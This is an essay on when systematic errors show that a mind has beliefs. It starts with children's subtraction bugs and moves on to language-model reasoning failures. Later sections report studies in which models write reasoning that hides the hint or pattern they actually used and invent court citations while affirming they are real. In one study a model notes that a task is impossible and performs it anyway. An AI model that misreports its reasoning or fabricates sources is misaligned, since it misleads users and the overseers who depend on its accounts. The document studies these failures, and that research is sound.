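Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, borrowed the word "bug" from programming for small flaws like these in an otherwise correct procedure. They wanted to identify where a pupil goes wrong and explain why. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports that they tested a list of nine subtraction bugs on the answers of 1,325 pupils to a 15-question test. The bugs accounted for more than 40% of the errors. On more than 20% of the answer sheets, every answer was exactly what one bug would produce, and another 20% came close.

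The analysis also picked out 107 pupils who had missed all six questions that required borrowing from a zero. A teacher counting marks would have seen that they all scored 60%, and might have decided that they all needed more practice at subtraction in general.

Still, the bugs left more than half of the errors unexplained. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that several such diagnostic programs failed for about half of the children analysed. Some of the unexplained errors are probably slips, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, which experts also make. But a slip can lead to a false belief, as it did if the lemonade boy really thought he owed 11 cents. So errors need not be systematic to justify attributing beliefs.

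### When the rule keeps changing

If a bug reflects something a pupil believes, we might expect it to last. In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) reports that 49% of the third-graders in one study had stable subtraction bugs, compared with 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. Pupils with a stable bug often still had it two days later, and some still had it six months later.

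VanLehn attributes the decline to older children knowing the correct method, since 19%, 39% and 60% of pupils in the three grades had no bugs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share with stable bugs among the other pupils still falls, from about 60% in third grade to about a third in fifth.

Other pupils switched from one bug to another, sometimes in the middle of a test. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain this by supposing that a pupil with an incomplete procedure sometimes gets stuck. They call getting stuck an *impasse* and whatever the pupil does to get past it a *repair*.

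For example, the textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing with two-column sums such as 65 − 19. There, the column to borrow from is both next to the units and the leftmost in the sum. A pupil who remembers both descriptions will get stuck on 365 − 109, because no column fits both. She has at least three ways out:

- She can ignore "next to the units" and borrow from the hundreds, which gives 166.
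- She can ignore "leftmost" and borrow from the tens, which gives the correct answer, 256.
- She can skip that step and take nothing away from any column, which gives 266.

VanLehn reproduces the test of a pupil who did each of these at different points, and adds that he and Brown had predicted such switching before anyone had evidence of it. A pupil like this has the same half-learned instruction throughout the test. An observer who looked for one faulty rule behind all her answers wouldn't find it, and might attribute the whole test to carelessness.

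The two-column sums also fit a third description of where to borrow, "the tens column". A pupil who had learned this would get a ten for the hundreds column by taking one from the tens, which makes no sense. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, says that, as far as he knows, nobody has seen a child do this, and that several expert diagnosticians think nobody ever will. He and Brown call such procedures *star bugs* and consider it a flaw in a theory to predict them.

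The two views about errors would disagree about a child with a star bug. Her answers would be perfectly systematic, but experts on children's mistakes can't imagine a child giving them. We would surely still say that she thinks you always borrow from the tens column. The experts' surprise would be a very strange reason to deny that she has beliefs about borrowing.

### Several rules for one pattern

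Brown and VanLehn define a child's errors as systematic if some procedure produces her wrong answers. Taken literally, this definition rules out nothing, because a list of the questions with her answers is also a procedure. In practice, Brown and VanLehn look for a small change to the correct method that produces the same wrong answers, which is much harder to find by accident.

Even then, more than one small change may fit. Both faulty rules in the table give 125 for 143 − 28. We can tell them apart by setting another sum, but some rules make the same predictions about every sum.

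VanLehn's 1983 report describes two procedures for borrowing across several zeros, as in 5003 − 86, that would leave the same scratch marks. A pupil might treat each zero as a new borrowing problem, to solve before returning to the one that led to it. Or she might move left, turning zeros into tens until she reaches a digit she can reduce, and then move back to the right, reducing each ten to nine. VanLehn chooses the first procedure because it contains only one either-or choice, and he has separate reasons to think that children learn at most one such choice per lesson. So his evidence for the inner rule includes how children learn as well as what they write.

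Errors in algebra raise the same difficulty. Schoenfeld describes work by Clement, Lochhead and Soloway, who asked college students to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this University." Only 63% wrote the correct equation, S = 6P. On this and three similar problems, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers reversed the letters, as in 6S = P.

Interviews revealed two sources for this error. Some students translated the sentence word by word, so that "six times as many students" became 6S. Others understood the relationship and drew six students on one side of a desk and one professor on the other, but then wrote an equation that looked like the picture. The first group had a bad rule for translating sentences, and the second had a wrong idea of what an equation means. Because both groups wrote 6S = P, we can't tell from the answer alone which mistake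 a student made.

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question in language learning. Young children who say "goed" or "holded" are probably not copying anyone, since adults don't say these words. Many of the children said "went" first, which suggests that they later learned a rule for adding "-ed" and are applying it too widely. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature called a wug, and most could say that two of them were "wugs", a word they had never heard.

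In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple neural network to turn verbs into their past tenses, and like children, it went through a phase of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs. Nobody had given it a rule, and it consisted only of weighted connections between units. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that this phase followed a sudden change in the mix of verbs the network received. They may well have been right about that network. Still, "goed" on its own doesn't show whether a child has a rule in her head or a great many associations that produce the same error.

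VanLehn cautions that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". Brown and VanLehn made a stronger claim in 1980, when they wrote that bugs seem to be "complex, intentional actions reflecting mistaken beliefs about the skill". The stronger claim needs much more support, and a good fit between a rule and some wrong answers provides only part of it.

### Signatures in animals and machines

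Comparing the minds of different species is difficult because many different processes can produce the same behaviour. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) complained that researchers had spent over a hundred years on *success-testing*, or testing only whether an animal can solve a problem, and had produced much debate but little progress. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend looking instead for characteristic errors, biases and other patterns in how a human, animal or machine processes information.

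Suppose two animals can both pick the larger of two piles of nuts, one by estimating amounts and the other by counting. The first animal's errors should depend on the ratio between the piles, so it should find 16 against 20 about as hard as 8 against 10. The second should do worse on 16 against 20, because there are more nuts to lose track of. We can therefore tell the animals apart by which comparisons they get wrong, even though both can do the task.

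Comparing systematic errors is a sensible way to find out whether two systems work alike, but it doesn't settle whether either has beliefs. If a crow and a computer program made the same systematic errors, that would be some reason to treat them alike, but we would need to know that one of them has beliefs before concluding anything about whether the other does.

### The same wrong answer, or a different one each time

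Subtraction bugs and signatures are patterns across different problems. We can also give a system the same problem repeatedly and see whether it makes the same error each time. *Bias* is the part of the error that remains when we average many attempts. *Variance* measures how much the attempts differ from one another. If we measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, it equals bias² + variance.

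Imagine weighing a 1,000-gram bag of flour four times on each of three kitchen scales:

| Scale | Readings in grams | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1030, 1030, 1030, 1030 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 970, 1030, 970, 1030 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| C | 1006, 1042, 1006, 1042 | 900 | 576 | 324 | 0.36 |

The scales are equally inaccurate, but in different ways. You could fix A by subtracting 30 from every reading, and B by weighing things several times and averaging the results.

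Hägele and colleagues call the ratio in the last column *incoherence*. They calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. An incoherence of 0 means the system makes the same errors every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

For multiple-choice questions, each attempt assigns a probability to every option, so the researchers compared probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between them. Bias is the distance from the correct answer to the model's average distribution, and variance is the average distance from that distribution to the individual attempts. Two other distance measures gave similar results.

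The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models available in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

Across all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But when the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

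The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

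They therefore predict that when capable AI systems fail at hard tasks, they will tend to fail inconsistently, more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems that developers have trained towards a badly chosen goal, where they expect bias to dominate as the systems improve.

The incoherence ratio can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. If a new model cuts bias² from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 30, its incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The ratio also measures outcomes rather than aims. A pupil who copies from a different neighbour every day will hand in different wrong answers, although his plan never changes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a well-defined target, which leaves out hidden goals and most open-ended tasks.

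Incoherence also doesn't measure whether a rule explains the errors, which matters for attributing beliefs. A lookup table with randomly corrupted entries gives the same wrong answer every time you repeat a question, so its incoherence is 0, although no rule connects its wrong entries. The pupil who answers 365 − 109 with 166 once and 266 another time would score high on incoherence, even though what she had learned explains both answers well.

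We can still describe a system as having intentions when its errors are highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues do so when they illustrate an incoherent failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown.

### What the scale lacks

Scale A is the most obvious counterexample to the rival view. It errs in the same direction by the same amount every time, and nobody thinks it believes the flour is heavier than it is. A defender might answer that a stretched spring explains the error, not a rule or assumption inside the scale. But suppose the scale is digital and subtracts a stored figure for the weight of its pan from each measurement. If that figure is 30 grams too low, a false assumption inside the scale explains all its errors. Even then, most people would say that the scale needs recalibrating rather than that it believes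 something false.

One suggestion is that the pupil, unlike the scale, has reasons for her rule. Brown and VanLehn cite Young and O'Shea's account of pupils who borrow in every column, whether or not they need to. Such a pupil may have worked through a series of examples that all required borrowing, and concluded that it was an essential part of subtraction. Her conclusion is wrong but not stupid, and different examples would have led her to a different one.

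Responding to evidence in this minimal way isn't enough, though. We could build a scale that weighs its pan whenever someone switches it on. If you were lifting the pan slightly then, the scale would store too low a figure, and you could say that it had been misled. But it couldn't set one consideration against another, for instance by noticing that every bag in the kitchen seems to weigh 30 grams more than its label states and starting to doubt its figure for the pan.

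We could also look at how a system responds to evidence of its error. If our first pupil adds 147 to her answer, 424, she gets 571 instead of 523. She might then suspect her method and do 851 − 368 differently. This would be impressive, because checking one sum would have changed how she does another. The scale also gives the right readings after recalibration, but a person has to notice the problem and fix it.

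However, many believers fail this test. Some of VanLehn's pupils had the same bug six months later, and Schoenfeld warns that a teacher who only repeats the correct procedure is less likely to succeed than one who finds the bug. The adults in Wason and Johnson-Laird's experiment defended their choice of card with the disproof in front of them. Correction is therefore good evidence for a belief, but we can't require it before attributing one.

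It would probably help most to check whether the same assumption shows up in different tasks. Schoenfeld describes an experiment in which 17 professional engineers wrote an equation for a problem about the numbers of people buying sandwiches and hamburgers. Only nine got it right. The next day, without having discussed the first problem, they wrote a short computer program to calculate the number of beer drinkers at a party from the number of people drinking spirits. All 17 got this right, even though it involved the same kind of relationship. So the eight who failed on the first day weren't confused about ratios, but at most had a false belief about how to write one as an equation.

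The pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 17 = 45. Suppose we give her 52 sweets, she hands 17 to a friend, and we ask how many she has left. If she counts them, gets 35 and sees no conflict with what she wrote, then she has a belief about what to write under the line, but she doesn't believe that taking 17 things from 52 leaves 45. VanLehn suspects this is usual, because arithmetic procedures are virtually meaningless to most pupils.

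The digital scale uses its false figure only to work out what to display. Suppose we install it in a kitchen robot, which then adds too little flour to the dough, reports that a new bag is mislabeled, and sends a complaint to the mill. As with Dennett's improved thermostat, it becomes more natural to say that the robot thinks there is more flour than there is, because that one assumption helps explain several different things it does.

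Consistent right answers would tell us less than consistent errors, since a pupil who correctly answers 35 both on paper and with the sweets may have used two unrelated methods. If she answers 45 both times, it is hard to explain why unless both answers had the same source. Teachers use the same reasoning when they compare wrong answers to catch copying.

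## Language model reasoning errors tested against the criterion

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) quotes a short text from a version of GPT-3 in which someone recalls never having eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, although she always made it for them when they were a child. The two statements contradict each other, though either would be fine on its own. Andreas remarks that such errors may be grammatical, but that no author with coherent beliefs or goals would produce the text.

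This comes close to the imaginability criterion, but it requires a coherent author, and real authors aren't always coherent. Andreas thought models could often infer what an author believes and continue the text accordingly, and that the grilled cheese example shows what happens when this fails. He wasn't arguing that models contain nothing like beliefs.

Current chatbots seldom contradict themselves within three sentences, so the example is now mostly of historical interest. They still make other errors, and five kinds often come up in arguments about whether models reason. We can test each kind against the four meanings of "could imagine": an ordinary adult could make the error herself, could empathize with someone who made it, could reconstruct the reasoning behind it, or could have predicted it.

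### Judging an argument by its conclusion

"All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is easier to see if we replace roses with cows, even though the argument has the same form. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a *content effect*, or *belief bias* when it comes from how believable the conclusion is.

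*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues found that language models also show content effects, both on syllogisms (short arguments like the one about roses) and on Wason's selection task with the four cards. Other researchers found these effects in several more kinds of logical inference.

This error fits all four meanings. Most of us have accepted a bad argument for something we already believed, and anyone who has heard of belief bias can predict when the error will occur.

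Whether models still make the error depends heavily on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on syllogisms where logic agrees with common belief and syllogisms where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models did better when they agreed. Here are five of them:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
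|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |

The smallest model here does worse than chance on the conflicting syllogisms, so it isn't just guessing. Neither size nor training in step-by-step reasoning reliably removes the bias. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is more biased than an 8-billion-parameter version, and the Qwen model is biased even though it is a reasoning model.

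These results are awkward for the view that imaginable errors are evidence of belief. Llama 3.2 3B made many such errors and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost none, yet nobody would conclude that the small Llama model is the better candidate for having beliefs.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites some evidence about what happens inside the models. Kim and colleagues found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. One might describe a person who knows some logic but still accepts the invalid syllogism about roses in roughly the same way.

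### Five small kiwis

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave this problem to models, some of which subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) reports that adding one irrelevant clause to school word problems cut language models' accuracy by up to 65% in Mirzadeh's tests. Mirzadeh's team concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

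Few adults would subtract the small kiwis, but children make similar mistakes. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes pupils who turn the numbers and keywords in a problem straight into an equation, without thinking about the situation. In a well-known French example, many schoolchildren answer 36 when asked the age of a captain whose ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats.

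An adult can easily reconstruct the kiwi error, because nearly every number in a school problem has a use and "but five of them" sounds like the start of a subtraction. If she remembers being eight, she can probably imagine making the error herself. But this assumes that the model went wrong in the same way a pupil would, and we can't tell from the answer 185 whether it did.

Qu and Gomes looked inside one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find out. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 80 in this case. They argue that the model goes through four stages as it solves a word problem:

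1. It drops the details of the story, such as names and objects.
2. It settles which operations the problem needs.
3. It fills in the numbers.
4. It calculates the answer.

When a problem contained an irrelevant clause, the failure arose in the second stage. A small set of *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, used information from the clause. Some of these heads made the wrong operations more likely, while others made them less likely. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the second group by a single constant factor, the model solved about half of the problems it had previously failed.

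If the researchers are right, "it planned to subtract the five small ones" describes the error better than "it guessed" does. They couldn't read the plan directly because one problem has many equivalent formulas, so they inferred the planning stage by swapping internal states between pairs of problems that needed different operations. Strengthening a few components sounds more like repairing a machine than correcting a pupil, although a physical change can also improve a person's performance, as coffee does for a tired accountant.

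Later models still make this error. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that irrelevant details in school problems misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines a small Qwen reasoning model on problems with much stranger distractions. One problem begins with someone who has a cat and a dog, then adds a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. The model's attention to the irrelevant text was far higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. That sentence might baffle a person, but it's harder to imagine it changing their answer to a simple sum. So whether we can imagine being misled by an irrelevant clause depends a lot on the clause.

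### Walking to the car wash

Models sometimes solve a familiar problem but fail when a small change alters the answer. For example, it makes sense to walk to a bakery 50 metres away, but someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away has to drive, because the car must be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces this popular variant to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to the car wash. All four told him to walk.

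Many people took this as proof that models don't understand anything. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* says that human readers most likely said "drive". Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that when a survey firm asked 10,000 people, most did choose "drive", but only 71.5%. GPT-5 got it right 7 times out of 10, though 48 of the 53 models did worse than the people.

Some of the other 28.5% probably clicked without reading. Even so, ordinary adults do seem able to make this error, and the people who found it alien failed to predict how many others would make it.

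But a person who clicks "walk" has done something a little different from a chatbot that recommends walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows a model calling the question trickier than it sounds, recommending a walk, listing its reasons, and adding that the user should drive only if walking is difficult. It is easy to imagine a person giving the same wrong answer in a quick reply, but much harder to imagine someone writing all that without the car coming to mind.

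Wu and colleagues built 1,145 similar questions, each describing a task that something makes impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-powered car at a petrol station, and including numbers that could prompt a calculation. They tested 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused the task 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight of the models were below 30%. The researchers had kept only questions that a strong model failed during development, so these results are weak evidence of how often the error occurs in everyday use, but they show that strong models from 2026 still make it.

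On 44% of the questions, the model GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then did the task anyway. An employee does something similar when they cost a plan for a manager while knowing it can't work. But the employee has a reason to keep quiet, or at least to go along with the plan, and we don't know that the model had one.

When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact outside the task, models that had noticed the problem but complied often stated the fact correctly. This looks like a failure of performance rather than competence, because the models seem to have had the knowledge but not used it, like the engineers who got the equation wrong but the program right.

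The effect of the surrounding text is harder to compare to anything people do. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 trials after a short instruction to reason in a structured way. When longer prompts from a working product included the same instruction, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. An observer might reconstruct how the model reached each wrong answer, but she could not have predicted the drop in accuracy without testing the prompts.

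An IBM scientist quoted in the company's article says that the models failing this test are typically smaller or have "thinking" switched off. That may be right about the original question, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models fail on less familiar versions of it.

### Soup on the table

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of such errors with people's own. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects, each with a blank and two possible answers. For example, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". Some problems left out the outcome, while others gave the outcome and left out the cause. They tested 46 models and 142 people, and each person answered 55 problems.

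People got only 71% right, when guessing would have given them 50%. The table shows their accuracy on four of the 11 categories.

| Category | Example | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into a cup. Is it wet or dry? | 0.92 |
| An action leaves an object as it was | Ali fills the sink. Is the empty glass on the table wet or dry? | 0.79 |
| Compass direction of something distant | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Where is Chicago? | 0.64 |
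| Compass direction of something nearby | A box is east of Ali, who turns around. Where is the box? | 0.58 |

Both people and models did better on one of the last two kinds of problem than on the other. The two should be equally easy for anyone who understands compass directions, because turning around doesn't move Chicago or the box.

Gemma-4-12b, which had an accuracy of 61%, matched people best. Studdiford and Lupyan measured how much more strongly it favoured the right answer than the wrong one. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, this preference correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a category, individual problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, though this relationship was only moderate. Word frequencies and a simple measure of how surprising the text was did not fully explain this relationship.

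People and models made some of the same errors when a single word in a problem was changed. Both knew that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but when the soup was on the *table*, both tended to say that it still got warmer. Both could also tell where Ali must have been if pushing on a wagon made it move, but most answered incorrectly when told that Ali was pushing from inside the wagon and asked what happened.

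These people might not have been paying attention. To check this, the researchers tested a second group, and later in the session they repeated the problems each person had missed and asked for a justification of each answer. Accuracy on the first and second rounds correlated at 0.60, and some people defended their wrong answers. The paper also reports that getting a problem wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong the second time by a factor of 3.84. It isn't clear what comparison produced that figure, because the procedure as described repeats only the problems people missed. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in some places and 49 in another. Even with these problems in the reporting, the errors don't look like random slips.

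Studdiford and Lupyan then asked which parts of the models were responsible for the match. They studied attention heads, though they call them "neurons". They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of one head with its activity on a slightly different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. The difference between the problems was either relevant to the answer, such as "north" changed to "south", or irrelevant, such as "painting" changed to "mountain". This let them identify the heads that responded most to irrelevant content and those that responded most to the abstract relation.

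The activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get wrong. Switching those heads off also made the model much less like people, whereas switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning too.

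The experiment supports the claim about models better than the claim about people, since nobody switched off anything in a person. Even in the models, removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy. These heads tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage could disrupt everything that follows, while the comparison heads came from anywhere else in the model and were not matched by layer. Some of the lost resemblance may therefore be due to general damage to the model.

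It is also unclear whether all of these answers are errors. In another set of problems, 79% of people said that coffee on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove, but less than 1% said this of stew. People usually turn on a stove to heat stew, and seldom to heat coffee. Someone who answers "warmer" may be assuming that Ali is about to move the stew to the stove, which is a reasonable reading of a poorly written story. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, and asked only which answer was more likely.

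Whatever we call these answers, they clearly meet the first meaning of "could imagine", because ordinary adults gave them. Many people who say that failing a trivial variant shows a lack of understanding would presumably not have predicted that adults would answer this way.

### Where models and people come apart

The most accurate models in the same study matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average, because they avoided mistakes that people often make. However, DeepSeek-R1 did write longer chains of reasoning for problems that people found harder.

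A model that gets nearly everything right makes few errors to compare with ours, so its accuracy will track human difficulty less closely even if each error is ordinary. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that these models' remaining errors are strange. *Error consistency*, a measure that corrects for accuracy, handles this problem better than a plain correlation does.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments from cognitive science and found that larger and newer models matched human responses better. This seems to be the opposite trend, but both results could be correct, because many of the experiments have no right answer. For instance, participants might judge who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. A model can come closer to people's judgements about blame without making more mistakes.

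The same project also found that, on text experiments, the best model accounted for only 59% of the variation in people's average responses, whereas one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's responses. Models gave nearly the same answer each time, while people disagreed with one another. These figures suggest that models don't think quite like us, but they cover both right and wrong responses, so they don't show that the models' errors are alien.

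*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work on errors and divides many of them into errors that copy human biases and errors that people typically avoid. In one of its examples, if you tell someone a patient's blood pressure ten times as it changes and then ask for the latest reading, the earlier readings may make it harder to recall. The survey reports that this interference is much worse in language models than in people.

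Most children pass tests about what a character in a story falsely believes, but GPT-4 struggled with them. Newer models solve many of the standard versions but can fail after a small change in wording. An adult who has seen a few of these failures can predict others, and may recognise the confusion from her own worst days. But she would struggle to explain how someone who followed the first story could fail to follow the reworded one. These failures are probably the best evidence against Studdiford and Lupyan's side, although their results are a reason to check how people do on the reworded stories before calling the failure alien.

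### A court case that never happened

In 2023, a lawyer suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that relied on several nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a volume and page number. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, the answer was yes.

We can describe this error from the intentional stance by saying that the model lacked a reliable answer and gave its best guess, as people often do when an exam or an employer penalises them for saying "I don't know". From the design stance, we would say that training rewarded the model for producing text similar to what it had seen, so when asked for a legal precedent, it produced text that looked like one.

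Both descriptions could be true, but they are useful for different purposes. The first explains why telling the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer might stop it guessing. The second better explains what an invented citation looks like. The format is usually perfect, the names are plausible, and the errors are in the details that a reader can't check by eye.

Most adults have bluffed, so they can imagine what guessing is like, but this particular guess is harder to imagine. A person who makes up a volume and page number knows that she made them up, and if she then insists that the case is real, she is lying. The closest human parallel may be *confabulation*, in which people with certain memory disorders fill gaps with invented memories that they sincerely believe, and few of us can imagine what that is like.

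We could get some evidence by starting a new conversation and asking the same question ten times. If the model has something like a false memory, it should produce *Varghese* each time. If it is guessing, the names and numbers should vary. The result would help us choose between the two belief-based descriptions of the error, but it wouldn't show that the model believes anything, since a corrupted lookup table also gives consistent answers.

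In 2025, courts were still dealing with citations that language models had invented. How often models do this depends on whether they can look things up. For a related error, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) cites figures from the company Vectara, which tests whether models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and Gemini-3-Pro all had error rates above 10%. The model is given the document in these tests, so a lack of information can't fully explain the errors. Guessing from ignorance explains them much less well than it explains invented legal citations.

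### When the written steps are not the cause

A model can also give a correct answer and a false account of how it got there. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

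Nobody adds quite the way the model did, but it is easy to imagine a person giving a similar false explanation. The shoppers who preferred the tights on the right also gave reasons that had nothing to do with position. An adult who just knows that 7 × 8 is 56 might say she worked it out by a method she learned at school. The false explanation therefore fits all four meanings, even though the process it misdescribes fits hardly any of them.

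Detecting this error requires comparing what a model writes with what happens inside it, so there is little evidence on whether the models of 2026 make it when doing sums. Tests based only on models' outputs suggest that false explanations are common more generally. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. In another Anthropic study, from 2025, researchers added hints to questions for reasoning models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

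This is a problem for the third meaning of "could imagine". Suppose a model in Turpin's experiment wrongly picks A and writes four steps leading to it, with a small slip in the third. An observer finds the slip and feels she has reconstructed the error. But the model chose A because the earlier answers were all A, and it would have written a different slip if option A had been a different answer. The observer has understood an error that somebody could have made, but not the one the model made.

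Written steps may contribute to a model's answer. An experiment by Qu and Gomes shows how they can interact with the model's internal processing. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a problem and written working that lacked the last operation needed. Normally the model would continue with the missing step. But when they replaced one of its internal states with the corresponding state from an easier problem, for which the working was complete, the model was ready to give its final answer immediately. The swap had almost no effect at layer 30 and nearly its full effect by layer 36.

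So the model was comparing the written working with something like a plan of its own. An observer who read only the page could not tell why the model stopped or went on. People's written working is also only a partial record of their thinking, but we usually have a lifetime of other evidence about how people do sums.

### Errors copied from people

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including the mistakes. A model that predicts this text well will reproduce human errors for the same reason it reproduces human spelling. It might therefore make an error we can easily imagine without having any of the beliefs or confusions that led people to make it, much like the program written to drop a carry.

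Andreas illustrates how this could work with an imagined encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to the average for the first type, the network's statements matched that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

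This network has learned what each author would say next. Andreas doesn't think it has the first author's beliefs, or any other coherent set. He makes the same point about language models trained on text from many people who disagree. He thinks the beliefs belong to the authors the model is representing, and that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have any.

He also gives an example with GPT-3. The prompt described Pat, who has never seen a bowling ball and a leaf dropped together in a vacuum. GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that Pat is wrong. Nobody would count the false prediction as the model's own mistake. But if a prompt doesn't mention anyone like Pat, a model could produce the same false prediction because it resembles what a typical person would write, and readers couldn't tell from the text whose error it was.

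Developers now train chatbots to answer as a single assistant, which may give them steadier commitments than GPT-3 had, so Andreas's argument applies less directly to them. This further training can also introduce human errors. Song and colleagues explain that it relies on people's ratings of the model's answers and can amplify the raters' biases.

Some errors look human without being copied from people, though. The same survey traces some of the models' sensitivity to the order of information to their architecture, which processes each word using only the words before it. People are also sensitive to order, but not for that reason, so the resemblance would be a coincidence.

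Studdiford and Lupyan's results show how difficult it can be to say what counts as copying. Their problems were new, so the models probably hadn't read anyone's wrong answer about the stew. The models may have learned a more general expectation that food gets hot when somebody in a story turns on a stove. But people presumably have this expectation because they have often seen it happen and heard about it. If a model learned it from descriptions of kitchens and a person learned it partly in kitchens, their errors have different histories, but it isn't obvious that only the person's is a mistake. A pupil who learns a faulty way to borrow in subtraction from a bad teacher has also copied an error, but she still believes the method is right.

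One test is to ask the model to answer as someone else. If it gets a question about falling objects wrong but gets it right when asked to answer as a physicist, it already had the information it needed, and its first answer may have imitated someone who didn't. We can't be certain, because asking for expertise might also make the model work more carefully, as it might a careless student. But a person who believes that heavy objects fall faster in a vacuum won't get the right answer by pretending to be a physicist.

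## Arguments from language model errors to the absence of belief

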